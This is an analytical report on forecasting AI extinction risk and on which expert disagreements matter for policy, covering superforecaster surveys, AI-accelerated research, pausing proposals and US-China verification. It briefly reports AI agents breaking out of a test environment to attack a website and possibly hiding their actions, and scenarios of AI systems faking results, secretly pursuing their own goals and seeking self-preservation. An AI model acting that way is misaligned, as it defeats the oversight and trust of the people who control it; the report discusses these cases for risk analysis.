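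Each camp's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The skeptics' question was whether the median superforecaster would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. The concerned camp's was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say that their estimates had halved. For the median member of each camp, the skeptics' question scored 1.15% of the maximum and the concerned camp's scored 2.43%. The participants probably expected their peers to change their minds only for good reasons, which gives some support to using consensus as evidence. But these questions don't help a research funder much, because they don't identify the discovery that would change those people's minds.

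The two camps' top five questions overlapped only on their peers' opinions. The concerned camp cared most about alignment and war between major powers. The skeptics cared about technologies that could kill everyone and signs that AI was seeking power, such as an AI system swinging an election on its own. A study that answered one camp's questions would often not change the other camp's views.

Six questions had no expected update for the median person in either camp. They included whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year until 2030 and whether AI would become a partisan issue. Some may have scored zero because of their wording. Both camps thought it mattered whether AI systems tend to develop goals such as self-preservation, but a question about published demonstrations of such goals scored zero. One participant thought the demonstrations would be easy to produce, and another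 thought the answer would depend entirely on who was judging. With 11 people in each camp, most of the differences in the rankings could also be due to chance.

### What the camps agreed on over a longer period

Both camps expected very capable AI this century. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They differed much more about what would follow. The concerned camp's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450.

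The concerned camp put most of the danger before 2100, while the skeptics spread it over the next thousand years. This difference explains how their estimates for the whole period could be as close as 40% and 30%. Those estimates also covered more outcomes than the ones for 2100, including the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being.

Someone deciding whether the world needs lasting institutions to keep AI under control could rely on what the two camps agree on. But whether to halt the training of larger models this year depends on whether the danger is decades or centuries away, and the camps disagree about that.

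The camps also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Widening the definition of catastrophe didn't remove the disagreement. The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median skeptic gave a 1% chance.

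### Better questions from interviews

For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked each person to name events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. A conditional tree is a diagram that puts such events in order and shows how much each one would raise or lower the chance of what comes after it.

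The team turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters, who had all been skeptics in the adversarial collaboration, screened the questions for about a minute each, then spent about 20 minutes on each one that passed. For comparison, they also rated ten of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold Markets.

Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from forecasting websites (p = .025). The ratio was eleven for questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, but this was not statistically significant. The comparison favors the interviews, because the interviewees were trying to come up with questions that were informative about extinction, with a $1,000 prize for the best ones, while users of forecasting websites choose whatever interests them. Still, the comparison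 shows that a popular question can be nearly useless for forecasting the answer to a larger one.

A ninefold gain in informativeness is still small when the starting point is close to zero. The superforecasters' best question scored 6.34% of the maximum. It asked whether, by 2050, AI would kill more than a million people without anyone intending it, and experts would then judge that the world's response had not noticeably reduced the risk of a repeat.

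Their best question for 2030 asked whether AI systems would keep large numbers of people from voting, moving freely or using their money. It scored 3.55% of the maximum on average, mostly because of one forecaster. This person saw only a 0.5% chance of a yes, but a yes would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10%. That scenario therefore accounted for half of the extinction risk they saw, and the question scored 25% for them. It averaged about 0.5% for the other seven forecasters.

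Eleven concerned experts also rated some of the questions, with four to six people answering each. Their highest-scoring question, at 14.7%, asked whether the world would still lack an AI system that was both highly capable and aligned in 2070, which can't be known until then. After correcting for the number of comparisons, McCaslin and colleagues found no significant differences between individual questions in either group. The filter may also have removed good questions. As a check, the team had kept one randomly chosen question from the bottom half of the list, about AI systems buying goods on their own, and the experts ranked it second among the questions for 2030.

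Several answers together would be more informative than one. Seven superforecasters considered every combination of answers to four of the best questions. Their average estimate of the probability of extinction would be almost eleven times as high if all four questions had bad outcomes, and would fall by about 70% if none did.

By the time of that exercise, in early 2024, the group's average estimate had risen from 0.25% the previous July to 0.94%, because two people had roughly quadrupled theirs. The news or the effort of thinking through the scenarios could have changed their minds. Either way, such small probabilities are not very stable, and the scores depend on them. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, argues that single probabilities are often the wrong tool here because AI risk involves more ignorance than randomness. If one side of a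 die certainly has a star and three others might, the chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six. A forecaster who gave a range like that for AI risk could calculate only a range for the expected update.

Most of the questions from both projects have deadlines in 2030 or later, so it is too early to check whether people change their minds as they predicted. The 3-SAT algorithm that an AI model found in October 2026 may already have settled one question from the adversarial collaboration, about whether AI would solve novel mathematics problems, depending on the question's exact terms. Both camps thought a yes was unlikely, with the median skeptic putting the chance at 20% and the median concerned participant at 10%. But a yes would have left the skeptics' estimate of catastrophe almost unchanged, and the concerned camp's estimate would have been only slightly lower than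 after a no.

### Whether unfamiliarity explains the disagreement

Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, suggests another explanation, that many AI experts don't know the arguments. Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses, mostly from academic researchers. Their beliefs formed two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, while others expected it to act as an agent with its own drives. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. One such idea is instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that AI systems with very different goals will seek the same means, such as staying switched on. About 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

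This is only a correlation, and worrying about AI may lead people to read about its dangers rather than the reverse. Most of the safety researchers in the sample also came from a single fellowship program. The adversarial collaboration is fairly strong evidence that ignorance is not the main cause, at least for superforecasters. Its skeptics studied the arguments for a median of 80 hours and could repeat most of them, yet their median estimate barely changed. Machine-learning researchers might respond differently.

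Field's clusters also don't show which beliefs are cruxes. People who want AGI soon were more likely to agree that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, but they might still want AGI soon if they learned that we can't. To find out, researchers would have to ask them what they would think in that case, as the institute did.

### Where opposing arguments part

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) looked for the sources of disagreement without recruiting participants, by using language models to analyze what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and March 2026. The models broke each argument into premises and labeled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgment. The study then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones and identified the premises that conflicted.

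Koçak and colleagues focus on root disagreements, which would remain even if the two sides settled everything else.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgments | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Their conclusion that opposing sides "rarely divide over current facts" is a little too strong, since facts account for almost a fifth of the root disagreements, more than values do. But speakers disagree about facts only half as often as one would expect from how much they talk about facts.

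The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both consider human extinction unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks good AI systems can contain the failures of bad ones. Yampolskiy expects AI systems to modify themselves, and thinks humanity might not recover from a single failure. Research might show how well one AI system can contain another, but the disagreement about the pace of progress may not be resolved until we see how fast AI improves.

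The pattern is different for other risks. Nearly half of the root disagreements about jobs are about forecasts. Arguments about AI companions seem to depend more on values and on what counts as a real relationship, although Koçak and colleagues had too few of these arguments to be sure.

The method has limits. Podcast guests are not a sample of experts, and the reasons they give in public may not be why they hold their views. The models had to supply at least one unstated premise for 76% of the conclusions. Two human reviewers had no objection to 196 of the 200 arguments they checked, but they reviewed only how the models extracted arguments, not how the models classified the disagreements. It is still reassuring that the adversarial collaboration, which used a completely different method, also found disputes about how AI will develop and what it will do, with little sign of a moral conflict.

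### When a change of belief changes no choice

A large change in someone's estimate of the danger can leave their choice alone, while a small one can reverse it.

Suppose two regulators are worried about an AI disaster that would cost $1 trillion. One is considering a rule that requires outside testing. The rule would cost $1 billion and prevent one in ten such disasters, so it is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 1%. The other is deciding whether to block a single training run. Blocking it would cost $100 billion and certainly prevent the disaster, so it is worthwhile if the chance is above 10%. Each regulator can get the answer to one question before deciding.

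| | Testing rule | Training run |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster now | 25% | 10.2% |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 20% | 50% |
| Chance of disaster after a yes | 6% | 10.6% |
| Chance of disaster after a no | 29.75% | 9.8% |
| Expected update, as a share of the maximum | 5.3% | 0.03% |
| Choice after a yes | Require testing | Block |
| Choice after a no | Require testing | Allow |
| Value of the answer to the decision | $0 | $1 billion |

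The first question would have been among the best in the adversarial collaboration, with figures close to those for the concerned camp's top crux. It has no value here because the regulator will require testing whatever the answer is. The second question scores about 200 times lower, and the institute's filter would surely have discarded it. But there is an even chance that its answer is no, in which case the regulator would allow the run and save $2 billion on average.

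At least one participant, a skeptic, saw the problem and wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy, because both are "too damn high". The two camps' median estimates for nearly the same event were 1% and 32%.

McCaslin and colleagues argue that if the larger question matters a lot to policy, the smaller ones must matter to policy in proportion to how strongly they relate to the larger question and how likely they are. The example of the two regulators shows that this doesn't follow, because the expected update doesn't include the point at which the best choice changes.

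The measure has a practical advantage because nobody has to list options or agree on how bad a catastrophe would be. It can also rule out some questions, since a question with no expected update can't affect a choice that depends only on the chance of extinction. But most choices also depend on other things. The question about mandatory testing scored zero for both camps, but the answer would be very useful to an AI company deciding how many testers to hire.

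Like the expert panel's forecasts for slow and rapid progress, these forecasts don't show what a policy would achieve. The median concerned participant gave an 18% chance of catastrophe if governments adopted certain AI regulations and about 28% if they didn't. But Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants also considered what else would probably be true in a world with those regulations.

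McCaslin and colleagues propose a later stage of research in which forecasters estimate how much each policy would reduce the risk and what it would cost. A simpler change would be to ask participants which policy they would recommend under each possible answer to a crux. This would add a few minutes per question, but would have shown which of the 33 quick questions had answers that could change anyone's recommendation.

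## Which disagreements change AI strategy

One can judge whether a dispute about AI is relevant to a decision by asking who is deciding, which option each answer favors, and what evidence would show which answer is correct. The dispute over when AGI will arrive is rarely relevant by this test, because hardly anyone faces a choice that depends on the date alone.

In the RAND report on forecasting AGI, Sarma and colleagues trace much of the disagreement over arrival dates to three cruxes, which are easier to connect to decisions than the dates are.

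### The cruxes behind the dates

The key disagreement about AI capabilities is whether existing methods will lead to AGI if developers keep adding computing power and data, or whether AGI needs new ideas. The answer could change how a government divides its research budget. If existing methods are enough, the case for urgent spending on safety is strong. If they aren't, the government can concentrate on current AI systems and support several rival technical approaches.

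Both sides expect test scores to keep rising, so higher scores won't settle the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues would look instead at whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more can solve problems unlike those in their training data. But that evidence would come only after somebody had built the models, which is too late for a government deciding whether to allow such a training run.

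The diffusion crux is how quickly AGI would transform the economy. Sarma and colleagues point out that new unemployment insurance and retraining systems take years to set up, so a labor ministry should start on them now whether it expects rapid or slow change. The disagreement matters more to when the ministry should begin paying out, and how much. A ministry that expects rapid change should expand support before jobs disappear, while one that expects slow change can wait for data on wages and layoffs. Existing data fit both views. People took up ChatGPT extremely fast, but in a randomized trial by METR, experienced programmers worked 19% slower with AI tools while believing they were 20% faster.

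Researchers disagree about takeoff, meaning how quickly AI would improve after matching people at key mental tasks, and about whether outsiders would notice in time to respond. Some expect years of steady, visible gains. Others think automated research could compress years of progress into months inside a single company. A third group expects shortages of hardware, data or ideas to hold AI back no matter how much research it does.

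Some policies are worthwhile whichever side is right. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments hire technical experts, learn to evaluate AI systems, track their capabilities and maintain forums for international talks, whether AGI arrives in 2030, 2050 or through a completely different technology. They also want AI companies to invest in safety research and evaluation, and funders to pay for better forecasting and measurement. Other policies depend on the timeline. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense if powerful AI is close, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs suits a longer timeline.

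Their advice about when to reconsider a policy is less clear. They want decision-makers to set concrete triggers, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. But they also warn against treating indicators as trip wires, because AI has passed many remarkable milestones without much change in policy. The two recommendations are compatible if a trigger only requires a government to review its policy, though a review with no binding consequences is easy to ignore.

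### Whether automated research speeds up progress

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finding no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. AI was automating some of the work, but people remained involved. According to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), AI made 91.3% of DeepMind's code changes by September, but only 11.9% of the requests to merge new code came from AI working with fewer than three rounds of human instruction.

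Those two percentages help explain how AI can write nearly all the code without transforming research. If programming takes half of a project's time and AI makes it five times faster, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 5 = 0.6 of its original time, so it is only 1.67 times faster. Even instant programming would only double the project's speed. Thomas Kwa of METR has examined the gap between code output and research speed at Anthropic, though Kwa's colleagues disagree about the right assumptions.

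On November 29, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict the company's report. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) quotes an interview in which he called recursive self-improvement, where AI systems help design, train and debug their successors, a major factor in the company's growing capabilities. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) notes that he did not claim the process runs by itself.

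Both statements could be true. Sarma and colleagues point out that if each advance is harder to find than the last, a company may need more and more automation just to maintain its pace. AI could then be a major factor in every new model without speeding up progress. The statements were also made to different audiences, and a company has more reason to boast about self-improvement in an interview with a financial newspaper than in a safety report.

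The main evidence for a real acceleration comes from another company, Anthropic. A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in computing power didn't explain this. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

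The estimate is very uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyzes the tests, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. DeepMind and Anthropic may be progressing at different rates, or they may be measuring different things.

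This uncertainty could affect a decision at Anthropic, whose safety policy defines a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic crosses the threshold when overall progress is, or will soon be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. The company had said only that it "may imminently" do so. METR's range includes values above and below two, so a better measurement could show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

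The same dispute matters less to people who are deciding whether to prepare at all. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion held on November 27, DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil gave a 10–20% chance that AI would set off an explosion of progress within three years with a roughly fixed supply of computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo, of the *AI 2027* team, put it above 50%. Patel reports that both considered the situation serious enough to need a realistic plan in either case. They disagreed about pausing. Erdil thinks it would be premature, while Kokotajlo expects people to lose control of AI unless companies slow down substantially.

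Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion at 15%, and Kokotajlo puts it at 55%. The difference matters to a government considering a pause only if its break-even point lies between the two. If a pause would do 30% as much harm as it would prevent in an explosion, it is worthwhile when the chance of an explosion is above 30%, so Kokotajlo's estimate favors a pause and Erdil's doesn't. If it would do only 5% as much harm, both estimates favor a pause, and if it would do 60% as much, neither does.

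In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) doubts that safety discussions should revolve around whether one happens. That seems right for decisions about AI that can already help people attack computer networks, because such a model is dangerous even if it never improves itself. But it seems wrong for decisions about Anthropic's threshold or a law about automated research.

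People's everyday experience of AI doesn't help much in judging whether AI is speeding up research. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel discusses a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like the progress Patel describes. But AI could speed up research inside a few companies long before it changes most jobs. A company could test this better by randomly assigning some research projects to use an older model for a few months, then comparing the results. Several companies could run the same test with outside evaluators watching. They should probably do it soon, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

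### Whether AI can do alignment research

An AI company that lets its models do more of its research has to decide whether to trust them with alignment research as well. If the models can do that work and people can check it, the company should give them a lot of computing power for it. If not, it should rely on human researchers and slow its other work until those researchers catch up.

Optimists can point out that existing models mostly seem well behaved. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of mid-July were low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Patel, Erdil and Kokotajlo discussed how much it matters that current AI systems seem fairly nice. People can switch these systems off, so their good behavior may be weak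 evidence of how a system would behave if people couldn't.

Pessimists can point to a hack that Thompson (2026) describes in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*. OpenAI's agents coordinated to break out of a test environment and attack the website Hugging Face. The company's controls failed, but there was some good news. The agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages and often wrote out their reasoning, so people could reconstruct what had happened, though future agents might be better at hiding their actions.

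Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, expects better grading of models' work to help for the next few model generations. But he says in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, that no single existing approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The chance that at least one approach works could be higher. For three independent methods with a 40% chance each, it would be 78%. If all three rely on the same mistaken assumption, though, adding the second and third may barely help. Even if one method worked, developers would still have to find out which one before relying on it.

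Christiano hopes that AI systems will find a solution while they are rapidly improving. But people would then have to trust those systems' work when they understand the systems least. In the more pessimistic ending of *AI 2027*, the AI systems that do the research pass their own goals, rather than their developers', on to the next generation. Misalignment might also limit the danger, an idea that came up in the November debate. A company gains little from automated researchers that fake their results, so it may have to fix some problems before it can speed up at all.

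AI is likely to help most with faults that people can see. METR's evidence of acceleration came mostly from tasks with clear answers, but alignment research often has no known answers to check results against. AI could therefore double the pace of capabilities work while speeding up alignment much less, which would be a serious problem for a company that plans to rely on automated safety research.

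Researchers could test whether AI systems can do alignment research by planting hidden flaws in a model and asking the systems to find and repair them without saying what the flaws are. If the systems succeed repeatedly, including on models more capable than themselves, a company has better grounds to delegate alignment research to them. The test would reveal less about flaws that no human has thought to plant. A funder who is unsure whether AI can do alignment research has reason to support methods for checking it, since human and AI researchers would both need them.

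### Whether to slow down, and how

"Slowing down AI" covers several proposals that a legislature would have to treat separately. The mildest is in *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026 signed by more than 1,100 employees of AI companies. It asks the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. People who disagree about whether to slow down now can still support such tools, because a government that has them doesn't have to use them.

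Dario Amodei went further in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposes a general pause but wants Congress to require risk assessments and outside testing at the leading developers, place evaluators inside them, and let the government block dangerous training. Huxiu reports that a company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a breakthrough model to help build the next one.

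Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, adds that alignment would also have to be ready. The Pause AI movement wants a broader halt to training the most powerful systems.

The cost of Amodei's waiting period depends on how much the new model would have sped up research. Imagine that the next model requires 360 days of work at the pace the company can reach with its old model, and that the new one doubles this pace. Without the rule, the work takes 180 days. With a 90-day wait, the company completes 90 days' worth of work using the old model, then does the remaining 270 days' worth in 135 days. It finishes after 225 days, so a 90-day wait delays it by only 45 days. More generally:

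delay = length of the wait × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up)

If the new model makes research 1.1 times as fast, the delay is about eight days, and if it makes no difference, there is no delay. The rule would therefore barely slow companies down if DeepMind's October finding holds generally, and would slow them down most where automation is speeding them up. So legislators can adopt the rule without first settling the dispute over automated research. A full halt lacks this advantage because it stops useful work whether or not AI is about to improve itself. The calculation leaves out the cost of testing and paperwork, and a company might try to avoid the wait by claiming that its new model is unfinished.

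David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects on different grounds. He called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December, meaning that an industry shapes rules to suit itself. Someone could accept everything Amodei says about danger and still share this worry. Sarma and colleagues also warn that compliance costs can favor large companies over startups. If testing costs $20 million, it adds 0.2% to the cost of a $10 billion training run but 20% to the cost of a $100 million one.

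Congress could address that objection without settling any question about superintelligence. It could estimate what companies of different sizes would pay, exempt systems below a certain capability, and have an independent body write the tests. Amodei's plan applies only to the leading developers, which weakens the objection, though a startup that hoped to join them would still face the cost. If Sacks would still oppose the plan after these changes, the disagreement must be about something else, such as how much power the government should have over companies.

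The evidence that would justify a full halt may be impossible to get in time. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, and argues that the answers will come too late. A method that controls today's models may fail on much more capable ones, and developers can't be certain whether it will work until they build them, so a legislator who waits for proof is in effect deciding to let development continue.

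### Whether the United States and China could check an agreement

The US government has to decide whether to negotiate limits with China or try to stay ahead. If each country can detect the other's violations, an agreement could let both slow down without trusting each other. If not, the US has more reason to protect its lead and its secrets.

How good detection must be depends on what a country gains by cheating. Suppose a government gains 3 from a secret violation that goes unnoticed and loses 6 if the other side discovers it. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below one in three. Raising this chance from 20% to 50% through better monitoring would turn an expected gain of 1.2 into an expected loss of 1.5, so research on monitoring could change both governments' choices. Engineers can test monitoring methods by having one team hide a training run and another try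 to find it.

The dispute between Erdil and Kokotajlo affects what the inspectors would have to look for. If rapid progress requires ever more chips, the two countries can learn a lot by counting chips and measuring electricity use. If AI can improve itself a great deal on a fixed supply of chips, they would also need to know what each data center is being used for. An agreement that tracks only chips and electricity might therefore look adequate to Erdil but nearly useless to someone who shares Kokotajlo's expectations.

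Christiano warns that China could steal a rapidly improving American system, and that US companies would then be unable to slow down even if their own models were going wrong. Better protection against theft would give the US more room to slow down unilaterally and would also help it in a race, so in this respect it is worthwhile whether or not an agreement is possible.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP that the team tried to write a good ending with a long slowdown, so that it didn't depend on solving alignment in two or three months, but couldn't find geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic. This is only weak evidence about what governments could do, since diplomats sometimes reach agreements that few people expected. But it suggests that advocates of a long pause should explain how rival countries would keep to it. Both endings of *AI 2027*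 include a deal between the US and China, and in one of them the AI systems on both sides are secretly misaligned, which inspectors could miss even if they counted chips correctly.

Whether the two governments want an agreement is a separate matter. Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed the US should stop antagonizing China if it expects to need a global treaty. Others would rather keep pressuring China. *The five most important debates in AI right now* (Lee and Thompson, 2026) includes whether the US should sell chips to China. People who agree on how well monitoring works may still disagree about chip sales, because some care more about American superiority than about reducing a shared danger.

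### Disputes that evidence can't settle

Sarma and colleagues want experts to separate disagreements about facts, theoretical models and values. Each kind calls for a different response. Measurements can help resolve disagreements about facts, and researchers can test the predictions of rival models. Disagreements about values require negotiation, a vote or a decision by someone with authority.

*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) makes both kinds of claim in its case against a pause. It argues that a pause would probably end the investment boom and be hard to reverse, which economists could study by looking at earlier technologies that lost their funding. It also argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, which an economist can't check.

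Suppose two people rate extinction at 0 and a good future with superintelligence at 100, but one rates a future without superintelligence at 20 and the other rates it at 95. If both accept a 10% risk of extinction, building superintelligence is worth 90 to each of them, so the first would build it and the second wouldn't. A study that raised their estimate of the risk to 30% would change neither choice. The first would decide against building it only if the risk were above 80%, and the second would build it only if the risk were below 5%. Evidence about the risk can still change the choices of people whose ratings fall between these two.

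Some disagreements come from conflicts of interest. Two governments might agree on every fact and share moral views, yet each might prefer that the other slow down first. Better evidence won't remove that conflict, but a deal that makes slowing down worthwhile for both might. To identify the kind of dispute, an organizer can ask each side what it would recommend if the other were right about the facts. If its answer still differs from the other side's recommendation, more research on those facts is unlikely to bring agreement.

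### Choosing without agreed probabilities

Even when a dispute is about facts, a government may have to act before anyone settles it. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set out a method for such cases in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts start with the policies and look for the futures in which each would fail, instead of first agreeing on the most likely future and choosing the best policy for it. Lempert and colleagues later developed the method as *robust decision making*.

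The parties first list the policies, the uncertainties, the outcomes they care about, and one or more models that connect them. They don't need to agree on probabilities. A computer then calculates how each policy would perform in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. For each future, the analysts calculate each policy's regret, which is how much worse it does than the best available policy.

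In this example, a legislature is unsure whether automated research will greatly speed up AI and whether alignment will be hard. The scores are invented and run from 0 to 100, with regret in brackets.

| Policy | Fast, hard | Fast, easy | Slow, hard | Slow, easy | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 0 (70) | 100 (0) | 60 (15) | 100 (0) | 70 |
| Waiting period and outside tests | 40 (30) | 85 (15) | 75 (0) | 97 (3) | 30 |
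| Immediate halt | 70 (0) | 30 (70) | 60 (15) | 30 (70) | 70 |

The waiting period is the best policy in only one of the four futures, but it never does terribly. Next, the analysts look for the conditions that make a promising policy fail. When there are thousands of futures, they use statistical methods to find a simple description of the failures. With only four, it is obvious that the waiting period does badly when progress is fast and alignment is hard.

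The parties can then try to repair the policy, for example by adding a halt that begins only if evaluators find both rapid acceleration and failed alignment tests. Suppose this version would score 60, 80, 72 and 95. Its regrets are 10, 20, 3 and 5, so its largest regret is 20 instead of 30. The legislature now has a better option than any it started with, without anyone changing their forecast.

The new version gains 20 points in the fast, hard future and loses between 2 and 5 points in the others, so it is worth adopting if the chance of the fast, hard future is above 20%, and not if it is below about 9%. Between those figures, the choice depends on which of the other futures is most likely. Someone who gives rapid acceleration a 15% chance and thinks alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy would put the fast, hard future at 7.5% and keep the simpler law. Someone who gives rapid acceleration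 a 55% chance and has the same view of alignment would put it at 27.5% and prefer the new version. If they care about the difference between two fairly similar laws, they only have to settle whether the chance is closer to 5% or 25%.

The method can't produce scores that everyone accepts. Someone who thinks going without superintelligence would be a disaster might give the immediate halt 5 points in every future, while someone who cares most about avoiding extinction might give it 90. Analysts can repeat the calculation with each set of values and look for a policy that does well with all of them, but there may not be one. The results also depend on what the analysts thought to include, as they do in value-of-information calculations.

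### Where robust actions run out

Governments could reasonably start with robust actions and leave experts to argue about the rest. Legislators can require the transparency that both sides accept in the joint essay on *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* without first deciding who is right about the future. The same goes for RAND's recommendations on technical expertise and evaluation. But a government may not be able to afford every robust action, and it will still have to choose between options that exclude each other.

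Two projects can both be worthwhile on any timeline and still compete for the same money. For example, a program to train AI evaluators might be worth 100 if AGI arrives after 2032 but only 10 if it arrives sooner, because few trainees would have finished. Better protection against theft might be worth 50 in either case. A funder who can afford only one should choose the protection if the chance of early AGI is above about 56%, and the training otherwise. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many of their proposed preparations wouldn't mature in time on the shortest timelines. Summit attendees who shared a concern about the same risks but expected different timelines also wanted to divide resources differently.

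Some choices don't allow a compromise. A government can't halt a training run and also let it finish, and a developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back. Keeping both options open sometimes means delaying, which one side opposes. A conditional halt like the one in the example reduces the conflict until evaluators report that the conditions have been met. Then officials have to choose, and a company that is about to lose billions will probably dispute the report.

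A policy can also look robust across timelines only because the people assessing it share certain goals. Sarma and colleagues, for example, advise continued support for innovation on any timeline and treat the US competitive advantage as part of a robust strategy. Someone who wants a worldwide halt would object to the first, and a Chinese official would object to the second.

For disputes that remain after the robust actions, a funder can look for the evidence most likely to change a particular choice:

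| Question | Who decides | If yes | If no | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can existing methods reach AGI? | A government dividing its research budget | Spend urgently on safety for those methods | Support several rival approaches | Very large models' success on unfamiliar problems |
| Would AGI change the economy quickly? | A labor ministry | Expand support before layoffs appear | Expand it as layoffs appear | Measured productivity and job losses, though today's figures fit both answers |
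| Does automated research double the pace of progress? | Anthropic, under its own safety policy | Treat the acceleration threshold as crossed | Keep monitoring | Random trials with older and newer models at several companies |
| Can AI do alignment research that people can check? | The head of an AI company | Give it much more computing power | Rely on people and slow other work | Tests with hidden, deliberately planted flaws |
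| Is a dangerous acceleration likely before safeguards are ready? | Congress | Prepare a conditional or immediate halt | Use a waiting period and outside tests | Independent measurements of pace and alignment, which may come too late |
| Can the US and China detect violations? | The US and Chinese governments | Negotiate limits, if both want them | Protect secrets and reduce the risks at home | Exercises in which one team hides a training run and another looks for it |

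## How to weight agreed and contested questions in a research agenda

A funder usually can't pay for every study that might change someone's choice, so it has to compare them. The formulas for the value of a perfect answer leave out what a real study costs and the chance that its answer is wrong.

### The value of a study that may be wrong

The formula for an imperfect study is:

value of a study = E[ maxₐ E[ U(a, s) | r ] ] − maxₐ E[ U(a, s) ]

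Here r is the study's result, and the outermost E averages over the possible results. The decision-maker learns what the study found, which may be mistaken, rather than the true answer. Doss-Gollin breaks the calculation into three steps. The first is to work out how likely each result is. The second is to update the probabilities after each result, using Bayes' rule, and find the best option. The third is to average over the results.

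An imperfect answer can't be worth less than zero or more than a perfect answer, according to a theorem named after the statistician David Blackwell. In Doss-Gollin's umbrella example, a forecast that correctly predicts 90% of wet days and 80% of dry days is worth $1.45, about 41% of the $3.50 value of a perfect forecast.

The cost of the study then has to come off:

net value = value of the study − cost of the study

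The expected value of a study's information and the cost of the study need to be in the same units, such as money or years of healthy life. Statisticians call the value minus the cost the expected net benefit of sampling, as in *Value of Information: Sensitivity Analysis and Research Design in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* (2017).

In the funder example, the foundation will choose Project C, which averages 70, unless it learns something that favors another project. Suppose it can commission a study of question Z (whether the new technique will scale) that gives the right answer 80% of the time. A study of question X (whether AI will automate AI research by 2030) would be right 70% of the time. The prior probability of a yes is 50% for both questions, so by Bayes' rule the probability of a yes after a positive result equals the study's accuracy.

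| | Study of Z, right 80% of the time | Study of X, right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the study says yes | 50% | 50% |
| Best project after a yes | C: 0.8 × 130 + 0.2 × 10 = 106 | A: 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76 |
| Best project after a no | A: 60 (C would average 34) | C: 70 (A would average 44) |
| Average with the study | (106 + 60) ÷ 2 = 83 | (76 + 70) ÷ 2 = 73 |
| Value of the study | 83 − 70 = 13 | 73 − 70 = 3 |

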